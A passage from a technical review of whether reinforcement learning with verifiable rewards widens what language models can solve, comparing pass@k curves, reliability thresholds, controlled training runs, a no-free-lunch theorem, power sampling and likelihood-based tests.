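Skywork-OR1-7B's curve ends almost exactly level with its base model's, yet 43 problems were solved by only one of the two models. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since they come from a single batch of samples. Even if training has no effect on a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128, there is a 37% chance of no successes in a new batch of 128. Of the 27 problems that the 1.5B base model solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 44% and DeepScaleR never solved 59%, so chance could account for much of the first figure and a good part of the second. On those of the 27 that the fine-tuned models did solve, the typical success rate rose sevenfold, which chance explains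 poorly.

The best evidence that many losses are real comes from resampling. In an earlier test of ProRL at 16k tokens, Yang found 22 lost problems and raised the number of attempts at each to 4,352. Thirteen still had no correct answer, which puts their success rates below about 0.07%. Correct answers to the other nine had become rare but had not disappeared.

Yang also looked at the trained models' answers to the lost problems, which made up 2% to 3% of the benchmark in the tests where the sampling curves crossed. More than 99% of the responses that Yang checked ended normally with a boxed answer, and checks by hand and by software found no correct answers that the verifier had missed. The responses converged on one wrong answer per problem. The most common wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of responses in the 32k tests and 88% in the 16k ProRL test, compared with 32% on problems that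 were equally hard for the base model but not lost. In half the cases, this answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

In one lost problem, the calculation must account for overlapping corner regions. The base model sometimes found the correct answer, 179/250. The trained model identified the overlap in its reasoning but then went back to the simpler calculation, and 125 of its 128 responses gave 89/125.

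Even when given most of a correct solution, the trained model usually failed on problems the base model had solved. Yang took nine of the persistently lost problems and had ProRL continue from the opening of a correct solution by the base model. Openings of up to 128 tokens produced no correct answers in 288 attempts. With 4,096 tokens, often nearly the whole solution, 17% of attempts succeeded.

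### Counting only reliable solutions

An overlap table based on single successes gives the same credit for solving a problem once in 128 attempts as for solving it every time. Dragoi and colleagues propose setting a minimum reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ (the Greek letter tau). For the 100-problem example it gives:

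| Minimum success rate (τ) | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

At a low threshold, the measure shows how many problems a model can solve at all, and at a high one, how many it solves reliably. The area under the whole curve equals pass@1, which is the same for A and B even though their curves have different shapes. Which model looks better depends on the threshold, with A ahead at 0.2 and B ahead at 0.8.

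Dragoi and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning, on five kinds of generated mathematics problem that differed from those in training. Single-try accuracy rose from 8.3% to 17.9%. The share of problems solved at least 20% of the time rose from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. So the base model solved almost none of these problems reliably, and the trained model solved some. On the probability task, the base model scored far higher than the trained models at large k. But its coverage fell sharply when the required success rate rose from under 1% to 2.5%, so its lead came from problems it rarely solved.

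The threshold τ should be well above the accuracy of random guessing. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, so with a τ of 0.2 every problem would count as solved. Estimates near the threshold also need many samples. With only eight samples, a model that solves a problem on 70% of attempts has a 26% chance of scoring at least 80% on it.

Cover@τ is still a total, so gains and losses can cancel, as in pass@k. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the threshold in the overlap table, counting a problem as solved only if the model's success rate on it in fresh samples is at least τ. At a threshold of 0.2, models A and B would both share the same 50 solved problems with the base model. A would gain the 30 hard problems, and B would gain the 20 hardest. The base model's success rates distinguish the two kinds of gain, since it solves A's 30 problems at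 a rate of 5% and has no observed successes on B's 20.

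## What the curves show at large sample counts

The matching N doesn't measure how well the fine-tuned model does when it also gets many attempts. We can see why this matters by adding another fine-tuned model, C, to the invented 100-problem benchmark from the previous section. Like models A and B, C scores 62.5% on a single try. It solves the 50 easy problems 95% of the time and 15 of the 30 hard ones every time, and it never solves the rest.

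| Attempts (k) | Base model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 11 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| 32 | 74.2% | 80.0% | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| 128 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |

The matching N is 11 for all three fine-tuned models. By 128 attempts, the base model has caught up with model A (convergence) and overtaken model C (crossover), but still trails model B by 20 points (lasting separation). "Lasting" means only that the gap persists to the largest k measured, since the curves of real models would all approach 100% with unlimited attempts.

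### What each pattern supports

If the curves converge, the trained model solves no more problems than its base model when both get many attempts, which fits the view that training made existing solutions more reliable. But the curves also converge when the benchmark is so easy, or its answers so easy to guess, that both models approach 100%. They can also converge when the trained model solves some problems that the base model doesn't but fails on as many that the base model does solve.

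One way to avoid the last difficulty is to sample only on problems where fine-tuning helped. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved them on 23.5% of attempts, and solved each at least once in 64 attempts. This is good evidence that the base model could already solve those 29 problems, although it could have guessed some answers in 64 attempts because they are often small whole numbers.

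A crossover suggests that training made some of the base model's rarer solutions even rarer. The trained model may still have learned something, since it can start solving some new problems and stop solving a larger number of old ones. A crossover can also appear because the base model gives more varied answers and so makes more lucky guesses, or because both models are sampled at a temperature that is too low for the trained model. It may also be noise, as Yang's audit of nine public models showed.

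A gap between the trained and base models that persists at large k is the best evidence that training let the model solve new problems, but it also appears when something other than reasoning holds the base model back. In one of Yang's comparisons, the trained model's lead over Qwen2.5-1.5B grew from 26 points at k = 1 to 38 points at k = 128. That base model left most of its responses unfinished, so much of the gap may have little to do with reasoning.

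Longer responses can have a similar effect. Suppose one long response from a fine-tuned model does as well as seven short attempts by its base model. The fine-tuned model's score at k then equals the base model's score at 7k, and the fine-tuned model stays ahead at every k until the base model's curve flattens. Plotting both curves against total tokens would reveal this effect.

### The evidence for crossover

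The best-known evidence for crossover comes from Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They compared models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task:

| Task | Models before RLVR | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC23, AIME 2024 |
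| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The models made 128 attempts per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the two small contest sets, AMC23 and AIME 2024. The trained models led with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually passed them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The largest gap the paper quantifies is on the 272 questions of Minerva, where the base Qwen2.5-32B led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

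Nine points is about 24 questions. The paper gives no confidence interval, but even if only one of the two models had solved each of 40 questions, the standard error would be only about 2.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Lucky answers are less of a concern than on AIME because many Minerva answers have complicated forms. But when Yang tested the same two models on 1,000 other problems, the base model led by only 2.1 points at k = 128. Training used only GSM8K and MATH problems, so the Minerva gap may reflect how narrow training affects performance outside its domain.

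On AIME 2024, RLVR models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B started up to nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. This evidence is weaker because the test has only 30 problems, and blind guessing would solve 64% of them in 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, the trained 32B model kept its lead.

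Unlike the RLVR models, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, while RLVR stays within what the base model can do. The claim about distillation is plausible, because the teacher's examples contain information the student lacked. But the distilled model also writes much longer responses, and the comparison counted attempts rather than tokens, so some of the gap may come from the extra tokens in each attempt.

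In a later conference presentation, they reported a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a much larger model trained purely with RLVR, and said their conclusion still held. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't establish a limit on what later training methods achieve.

### The same run can show two patterns

Yue and colleagues ran their own olympiad training on Qwen2.5-7B and tested the model at several stages. The table shows its scores on the 821 held-out problems and on MATH-500.

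| Model | Olympiad pass@1 | Olympiad pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

An evaluator who stopped at step 150 would report convergence. The trained model trailed the base model by 0.8 points on the olympiad problems, or about seven problems, which could easily be chance. It had also made most of its pass@1 gain by then. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points while pass@256 fell 4.4, which changed the result to a crossover.

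The choice of algorithm also mattered. After 150 steps, three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the olympiad problems (69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7%), and all six exceeded it on MATH-500. The claim that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large k is therefore too strong even for the paper's own experiments. The run does support the claim that long training on a small set of problems can reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

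### The sampling efficiency gap

To measure how far RLVR falls short of what the base model can already reach, Yue and colleagues defined the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. This gap is a vertical distance in points, unlike the matching N, which is the horizontal distance between the curves in attempts.

On the 821 olympiad problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, while models fine-tuned with the six algorithms had a pass@1 of 23.8% to 28.1%, a gap of 41.0 to 45.3 points. This gap is calculated from the paper's table of scores, and the paper's text gives a slightly narrower range. On MATH-500, the gap was only about 21 to 23 points.

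They took the gap of over 40 points to mean that current algorithms are far from making full use of the base model. This is right in one sense, because the best algorithm closed only 30% of the 58.9-point distance between the base model's pass@1 and pass@256 on the olympiad problems. On MATH-500, it closed 67% of the corresponding distance.

But training probably can't close the whole gap. A model would have to solve, on its first try and without an answer key, every problem that the base model solves at least once in 256 tries when an answer key is used to pick out correct answers. Some of those successes were probably lucky. The gap also depends on the number of samples, since a k larger than 256 would raise the base model's score and widen the gap without any change in either model. The gap measures unused room for improvement, and a large one doesn't rule out that training also taught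 the model something new.

### Longer training and wider search

ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released in 2025, is the most common counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Its developers continued reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a mixture of tasks, and argued that short training runs on narrow data had not shown what the method can do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises their claim as being that the trained model could solve a wider range of problems in tasks that its base model did badly, particularly puzzles about two-dimensional letter shapes.

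The released model doesn't show the same expansion in competition mathematics, where it was one of the two models with a supported crossover in Yang's 32k-token test. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested harder problems, chosen because common open models of up to 8 billion parameters had failed them in 1,024 attempts. ProRL and DeepScaleR also did poorly on these problems with 1,024 attempts each, although selecting problems that the base models had failed should, if anything, favour the trained models.

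These results are compatible. ProRL's base model had already been trained at length on mathematical reasoning through distillation, so it may have had few easy gains left in math and many more on unfamiliar puzzles. However, Sun and colleagues point out that the mixed training data make it hard to tell which part of ProRL's training produced its gains.

Adding training steps alone also stops helping eventually. *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up to ProRL, started from a checkpoint that had levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Further training with the original 16 attempts per problem raised its average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08, but the score then slipped down to 62.02. With 512 attempts per problem, the model improved again, and its programming score rose by 1.48 points, compared with 0.74 under the original method.

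Sampling more attempts per problem gives training more rare successes to reinforce. A solution that appears once in 200 attempts turns up in about 8% of groups of 16 and 92% of groups of 512. *BroRL*'s gains are small and are in average scores, so they don't show what happens at large k. Yue and colleagues tested large k after raising the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32. The trained model's pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

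Which problems drive the updates seems to matter more. Yuan and colleagues ran versions of training that updated the model only on problems with a particular success rate over eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it, by more as the success rate rose. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly found that ordinary RLVR left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, while a curriculum that took account of what the model could currently solve raised it above.

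*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a far larger pretrained model, with a trillion parameters, and tracked pass@1024 during early training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper concludes that training first extends what the model can solve and then makes it reliable within that range. The early rise would be expected if training unlocked new solutions, but it would also be expected if the model were learning to finish its answers in the right format.

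### Agents that search for information

All the models discussed so far answered in one go. In April 2026, Zhai, Shao and colleagues asked in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* whether the pattern changes when a model can use a tool. They argued that repeated attempts can't replace interaction on some questions. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director's name and then use it in a second search.

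Their measure, PASS@(k, T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with reinforcement learning and once with SFT on constructed expert examples. They then tested each model on 100 "bridge" questions, which need two searches in sequence, and 100 comparison questions, which need two independent searches. Each model made 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches per attempt. As a control, they also tested the models on 100 MATH-500 problems without the search tool.

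| Model | Bridge, k = 1 | Bridge, k = 64 | Comparison, k = 64 | Mathematics, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3% | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| SFT | 27.4% | 73% | 85% | 89% |

On the bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning started slightly behind its base model, caught up near k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64. This reverses the usual crossover, and Zhai and colleagues describe it as a genuine expansion of what the agent can do.

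The lead comes from only six bridge questions. The trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If training made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The control also shows that scores can move by more than this lead. The SFT model's mathematics score at k = 64 rose by 5 points, though there was no obvious reason for SFT on search questions to improve mathematics.

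Other results in the paper make the lead more credible. Zhai and colleagues drew separate samples for each limit on the number of searches, and the trained model led on the bridge questions by 4 points with one search, 4 with two and 2 with three. On the comparison questions, it also gained five and lost one. Together, the two kinds give ten questions gained and two lost, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. There may well be a small real effect, but the evidence comes from one training run at one temperature. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier in the same run led on the bridge questions by only one point.

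Even a real lead would not support the paper's claim that the five questions are beyond the base model "at any sampling budget". The base model failed all 64 attempts at each question, but its success rate on each could still be as high as 4.6%. The paper also attributes the gain to a change in how often the agent uses strategies that the base model already had.

### Tasks the base model almost never solves

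Public benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, and their overlap with the training data is unknown. Researchers can avoid both issues by inventing a task on which the base model's success rate is close to zero.

Sun and colleagues based a set of puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate per attempt is below about 0.023%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, it would solve at most about a fifth of the puzzles with 1,000 attempts each.

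Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress soon stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Finally, they used this partial credit only as a warm-up before switching back to rewarding complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

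This is the clearest kind of lasting separation, and neither luck nor a small sample can explain it. It shows that reinforcement learning can take a model from almost no success to complete success. It is less clear how far this result carries over to ordinary benchmarks, because the puzzles all belong to one family, and one method probably solves them all once a model finds it. The test cases also gave the model feedback on incomplete solutions, which a reward for the final answer alone does not.

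That extra information seems to be essential. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a graph problem that the base model never solved, and all four stayed at zero. Two of them were designed to reward intermediate steps, and they failed even with about five times as much training. They scored each step by how often attempts continuing from it reached the right answer, and none ever did. On an easier version, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, all four methods succeeded. Partial credit worked in Manufactoria because the test cases measured progress even when no attempt fully succeeded.

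### Controlled runs measured to 4,096 samples

Public models differ in their base models, data and length of training, so it is hard to say why one model's curve crosses its base model's and another's doesn't. To limit these differences, Yang trained five models from the same checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on problems from the same pool of 8,000. Four were trained with GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these used 4, 8 and 16 attempts per problem, respectively, and the fourth used 4 attempts with a KL penalty one-tenth as strong. The fifth model was trained with SFT on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with written solutions.

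Yang tested all of them on 3,000 new problems, starting with 256 attempts per model at each problem. Each model then made 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved 8 times or fewer. Every model had solved the other 2,300 more than 8 times, so those problems could hardly affect the comparison beyond k = 256, and skipping them saved a great deal of computing.

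| Trained model | First k at which it trails | Difference at k = 4,096 (problems) | 95% band at k = 4,096 (points) | p-value for a loss at any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 214 | −10 | −0.97 to +0.30 | 0.043 |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 178 | −17 | −1.22 to +0.09 | 0.008 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 234 | −16 | −1.21 to +0.14 | 0.045 |
| GRPO, weak KL penalty | 216 | −14 | −1.10 to +0.17 | 0.075 |
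| SFT | never | +24 | +0.23 to +1.37 | 1.00 |

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind to k = 4,096. Because they share a base model and a test set, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The losses are also tiny. GRPO with 8 attempts gained about 23 points at k = 1 and lost 0.57 at k = 4,096. Only that model's crossover met Yang's criterion, and only its p-value remains significant after correction for testing four models. At k = 4,096, all four bands include zero.

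The SFT model gained less on a single try, about 12 points, but it led the base model at every k, and the band around its lead excludes zero even at 4,096 attempts. The most likely reason for the difference is that the SFT model learned from written solutions that came from outside the model. This result supports Yue and colleagues' contrast between reinforcement learning and learning from examples, and the comparison isn't confounded by much longer responses.

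Lucky guesses could partly explain why the GRPO models did worse than the base model. In 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers and the GRPO models only 4.0 to 4.4, so the base model had many more chances to hit a right answer by accident. But the SFT model averaged 8.6 and still beat the base model, so variety alone doesn't determine which model does better. The 3,072-token limit may also have affected the results. In a separate test with about the same limit, 12.8% of the same base model's responses were cut off. A higher limit might widen its lead over the GRPO models and bring it closer to the SFT model.

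The agent study found the reverse, with reinforcement learning ahead at large k and SFT behind. Its SFT examples followed fixed templates, and SFT cut the number of different search sequences per question from 40.1 to 14.7, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 45.5. In both studies, the method that narrowed the model's behaviour most did worst at large k. Neither method always has the same effect on breadth. Yang's runs were 17 to 30 times shorter than those behind DeepScaleR and ProRL.

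### Must every gain have a cost?

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, October 2026) presents a theorem that offers a reason why crossovers might be unavoidable. It treats a model as a fixed set of solution strategies shared across all problems. On each attempt the model picks a strategy at random, according to weights that add up to 1, and each strategy has its own chance of solving each problem. Reinforcement learning shifts weight towards the strategies that succeed most often on average, and because the total is fixed, other strategies must lose weight.

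Suppose strategy A always solves 70 out of 100 problems and never the other 30, while strategy B always solves those 30 and never the 70. The base model uses A 60% of the time, and training raises this to 90%.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 80.3% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 94.4% |

Fine-tuning raises single-try accuracy by 12 points but lowers the success rate on B's 30 problems from 40% to 10%, and the base model is ahead from the second attempt onwards.

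The theorem has two parts, with different assumptions. The first part assumes exclusive specialisation, which means that for every strategy there are some problems that only it can solve. Any shift of weight then hurts the problems that depend on the shrinking strategies, so every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. (Liu also proves a version in which the other strategies may solve those problems occasionally, as long as they do so rarely enough.)

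To get from a loss on some problem to a crossover, Liu adds an assumption called fine coverage. It requires the problems with the lowest base success rate to depend entirely on strategies whose average success over all problems is below the base model's pass@1. The example meets this condition because B's average is 30% and the base model's pass@1 is 54%. Training then always reduces the weight on the strategies that the hardest problems need. Those problems dominate the score at large k, so the base model must eventually lead.

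Liu also calculates how high training can raise pass@1 in the example while limiting losses on individual problems. If no problem's success rate may fall below half its original value, the maximum is 62%. If none may fall at all, pass@1 stays at 54%, because under exclusive specialisation any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem.

The result changes if a good general strategy exists. Suppose strategy C solves every problem 80% of the time, and the base model uses A, B and C with weights of 54%, 36% and 10%. Its success rates are then 62% on A's problems and 44% on B's. Training that moves all the weight to C raises both rates to 80%, so the trained model leads at every k. Because C has the highest average success, sufficiently long training in Liu's model would move all the weight to it. The theorem therefore requires specialists that are close to irreplaceable, not just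 the best at their own problems.

If specialisation holds but fine coverage fails, training still lowers success on some problems, but the model may keep a strong strategy for the hardest ones. Liu's simulations produced a crossover in all 400 cases with fine coverage and in none of 400 without it, although the appendix gives 15% for what appears to be the same comparison. AceReason-Nemotron-7B lost some problems in Yang's test but led its base model at every k up to 128. This result is consistent with specialisation without fine coverage, but chance losses would explain it equally well.

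Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for a real language model. That would require identifying the model's strategies and measuring how well each works on each problem, which can't be done from success rates alone. Specialisation looks implausible for some tasks. In Manufactoria, a single method probably solves the whole family of puzzles, and learning it shouldn't make a model worse at any of them.

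A deeper limitation of Liu's model is that training can change how often each strategy is chosen, but can't improve a strategy or produce a new one. Real training changes the network's weights, which could improve every strategy at once, for example by reducing arithmetic errors. Liu concludes that reinforcement can't widen the reasoning frontier, but this conclusion is largely built into the model's assumptions. The theorem does explain how a loss at large k can arise even when training works exactly as intended.

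Liu's main empirical example, taken from Zhou's results for Qwen2.5-7B, does little to test the assumptions. The trained model led the base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and 3.0 at k = 64, then trailed by 0.8 at k = 256. That deficit is too small to establish a crossover without a confidence interval. Zhou's modified training method led at every measured k, and Liu suggests that its crossover lies at a larger k. This is possible, but the theorem gives no bound on the k required, so no finite set of samples could rule out a later crossover.

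## Other tests of whether the ability was already there

Oracle best-of-N shows whether passing answers turn up among the base model's samples, but not whether the model could pick them out by itself or how much training it would need to produce them reliably. Other tests address these questions, and their results don't always agree with a small matching N.

### Sharpening the base model without an answer key

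Karan and Du's power sampler tests whether a base model's own probabilities favour its correct solutions. It aims to raise the probability of each complete response to a power α, which they set to 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α applies the same power to each token separately, which gives different results. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented model that has to add 2 and 2. The model plans its answer 40% of the time and is then right 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses and is right 55% of the time.

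| Sampling method | Starts by planning | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 71% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16% | 74% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 55% | 86% |

A low temperature favours guessing because a guess is the likelier first step. But the probability of guessing is split between right and wrong answers, so the most probable complete response is the correct planned one, which the power distribution favours.

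Sampling exactly from this distribution would require adding up the powered probabilities of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. The base model writes the next block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
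3. The sampler computes r = [p(new)/p(old)]^α × [q(old)/q(new)], where p is a text's probability under the base model and q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce it. It keeps the new version with probability r, or always if r is above 1.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model starts the next block, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Karan and Du compared single answers from this sampler with single answers from models trained by GRPO on MATH problems.

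| Model | Benchmark | Base | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
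| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA-Diamond | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. However, the lower temperature alone accounts for most of power sampling's improvement in eight of the nine rows. With the score at a temperature of 0.25 as the baseline, power sampling recovers 61% of the remaining MATH-500 gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B. Power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi is also misleading, because GRPO had lowered that model's score below its base score.

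The sampler generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary response, and later work has tried to reduce this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with short trial continuations of several candidates, which made sampling roughly 2.5 to 11 times faster. They also found that a majority vote over 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH-500, above their own sampler (75.8%) and GRPO (78.5%), so a much simpler method can select the answer, at least on that benchmark.

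These samplers probably don't reach their target distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that two versions of a long passage often differ by tens of nats in log-probability, so the sampler almost always keeps the more probable one, whatever the value of α. They tested a cruder method that generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. When they fine-tuned the same base model to match the power distribution more faithfully, its answers became too short to be useful, because shorter texts tend to have higher total probability.

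This undermines the theory behind power sampling more than it undermines the evidence for latent ability. Both methods choose the answer using the base model's own probabilities.

The results of Zhang and colleagues are a bigger problem for the latent-ability view. They compared Karan and Du's power sampling with their own reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for three base models. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues sampled their base models at a temperature of 0.6, which already captures some of the easy improvement. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain.

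Best-of-N alone would have suggested a different conclusion on the same AIME problems. In a larger run with 512 samples per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 20.8% with four attempts, while the trained model scored 19.8% with one. The matching N is therefore at most 4, yet selecting answers using the base model's likelihoods didn't work as well as selecting them with an oracle. Training may have taught the model to recognise promising lines of reasoning, or the sampler may work badly on long responses. Under power sampling, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Failure under power sampling is therefore weak evidence that the base model can't select its own correct answers, though success is good evidence that it can.

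### How probable the new solutions were before training

A likelihood test takes responses written by the fine-tuned model and calculates how probable the base model finds them. It needs no new samples from the base model. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln P(token))

T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the base model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

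Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and collected 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RLVR-trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses, and that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution. Karan and Du saw a similar pattern across MATH-500, where the GRPO-trained model's responses were concentrated in the region where the base model assigned the highest probability.

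Two problems are a very small sample, but a larger one would not fix the main difficulty, which is that perplexity doesn't measure the combined probability of all the responses that use the same idea. Perplexity is an average per token, while the chance of sampling a particular response is the product of its token probabilities. A 600-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 therefore has a probability of about one in 10^47. The base model's own responses are individually just as improbable, so the low probability of a single response proves nothing by itself.

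Suppose a solution depends on one step that the base model takes once in a thousand attempts. If the rest of a 600-token response has ordinary probabilities, that step raises the perplexity only from 1.200 to 1.214. The solution described earlier, which needs 20 choices that each have a probability of 0.3, would have a perplexity of only about 1.25. Neither solution would stand out on a plot of perplexities. Low perplexity also doesn't show that a response is correct, since repetitive text can be very predictable.

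A more informative test is to estimate the KL divergence from both models' log-probabilities for the same responses and compare it with the bound for best-of-N. The result can contradict what a small matching N suggests. In the worked case, the new habit of writing "Wait" implied a larger change than selecting the best of 16 samples could produce. The evaluator should also look at the least probable tokens individually, because a decisive step may be among them. Some will just be unusual wording, so a large divergence doesn't prove that the model learned new reasoning.

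### How little training recovers the gain

Another test is to repeat the fine-tuning with very little data or very few adjustable parameters. If a handful of examples recovers most of the gain, the model is very unlikely to have learned the ability from those examples.

Talwar and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning on a single problem produced most of the improvement usually obtained from thousands. They also cite evidence that mathematical reasoning can improve when rewards are only weakly, or even negatively, related to correctness, even though the model could not have learned much mathematics from such rewards.

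*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which rank-1 LoRA recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. A rank-1 update builds the change to a weight matrix from two lists of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This is a much tighter restriction than the low-rank tuning in the worked case.

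These counts can understate how much the model learned. One problem may provide thousands of graded attempts, and 10,000 numbers can store a fair amount of information. A model can also learn an answer format from very few examples, so a poor baseline prompt could make a small training run look far more impressive than it is.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information directly. Their method applies to supervised training. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records its loss on the correct answer, measured in bits. A loss of 1 bit means that the model gave the answer a probability of one half, and 2 bits means one quarter. After training, the evaluator measures the average loss on unseen examples. The excess description length (EDL) over n training examples is:

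EDL = (sum of the losses recorded before each update) − n × (average final loss on unseen examples)

The sum is the number of bits someone would need to send the training answers to a person with an identical copy of the model, if both copies trained on each answer as it arrived. The second term is the number of bits they would need to send the same number of new answers after training. The difference is the information from the training data that the model has absorbed and can use on new examples.

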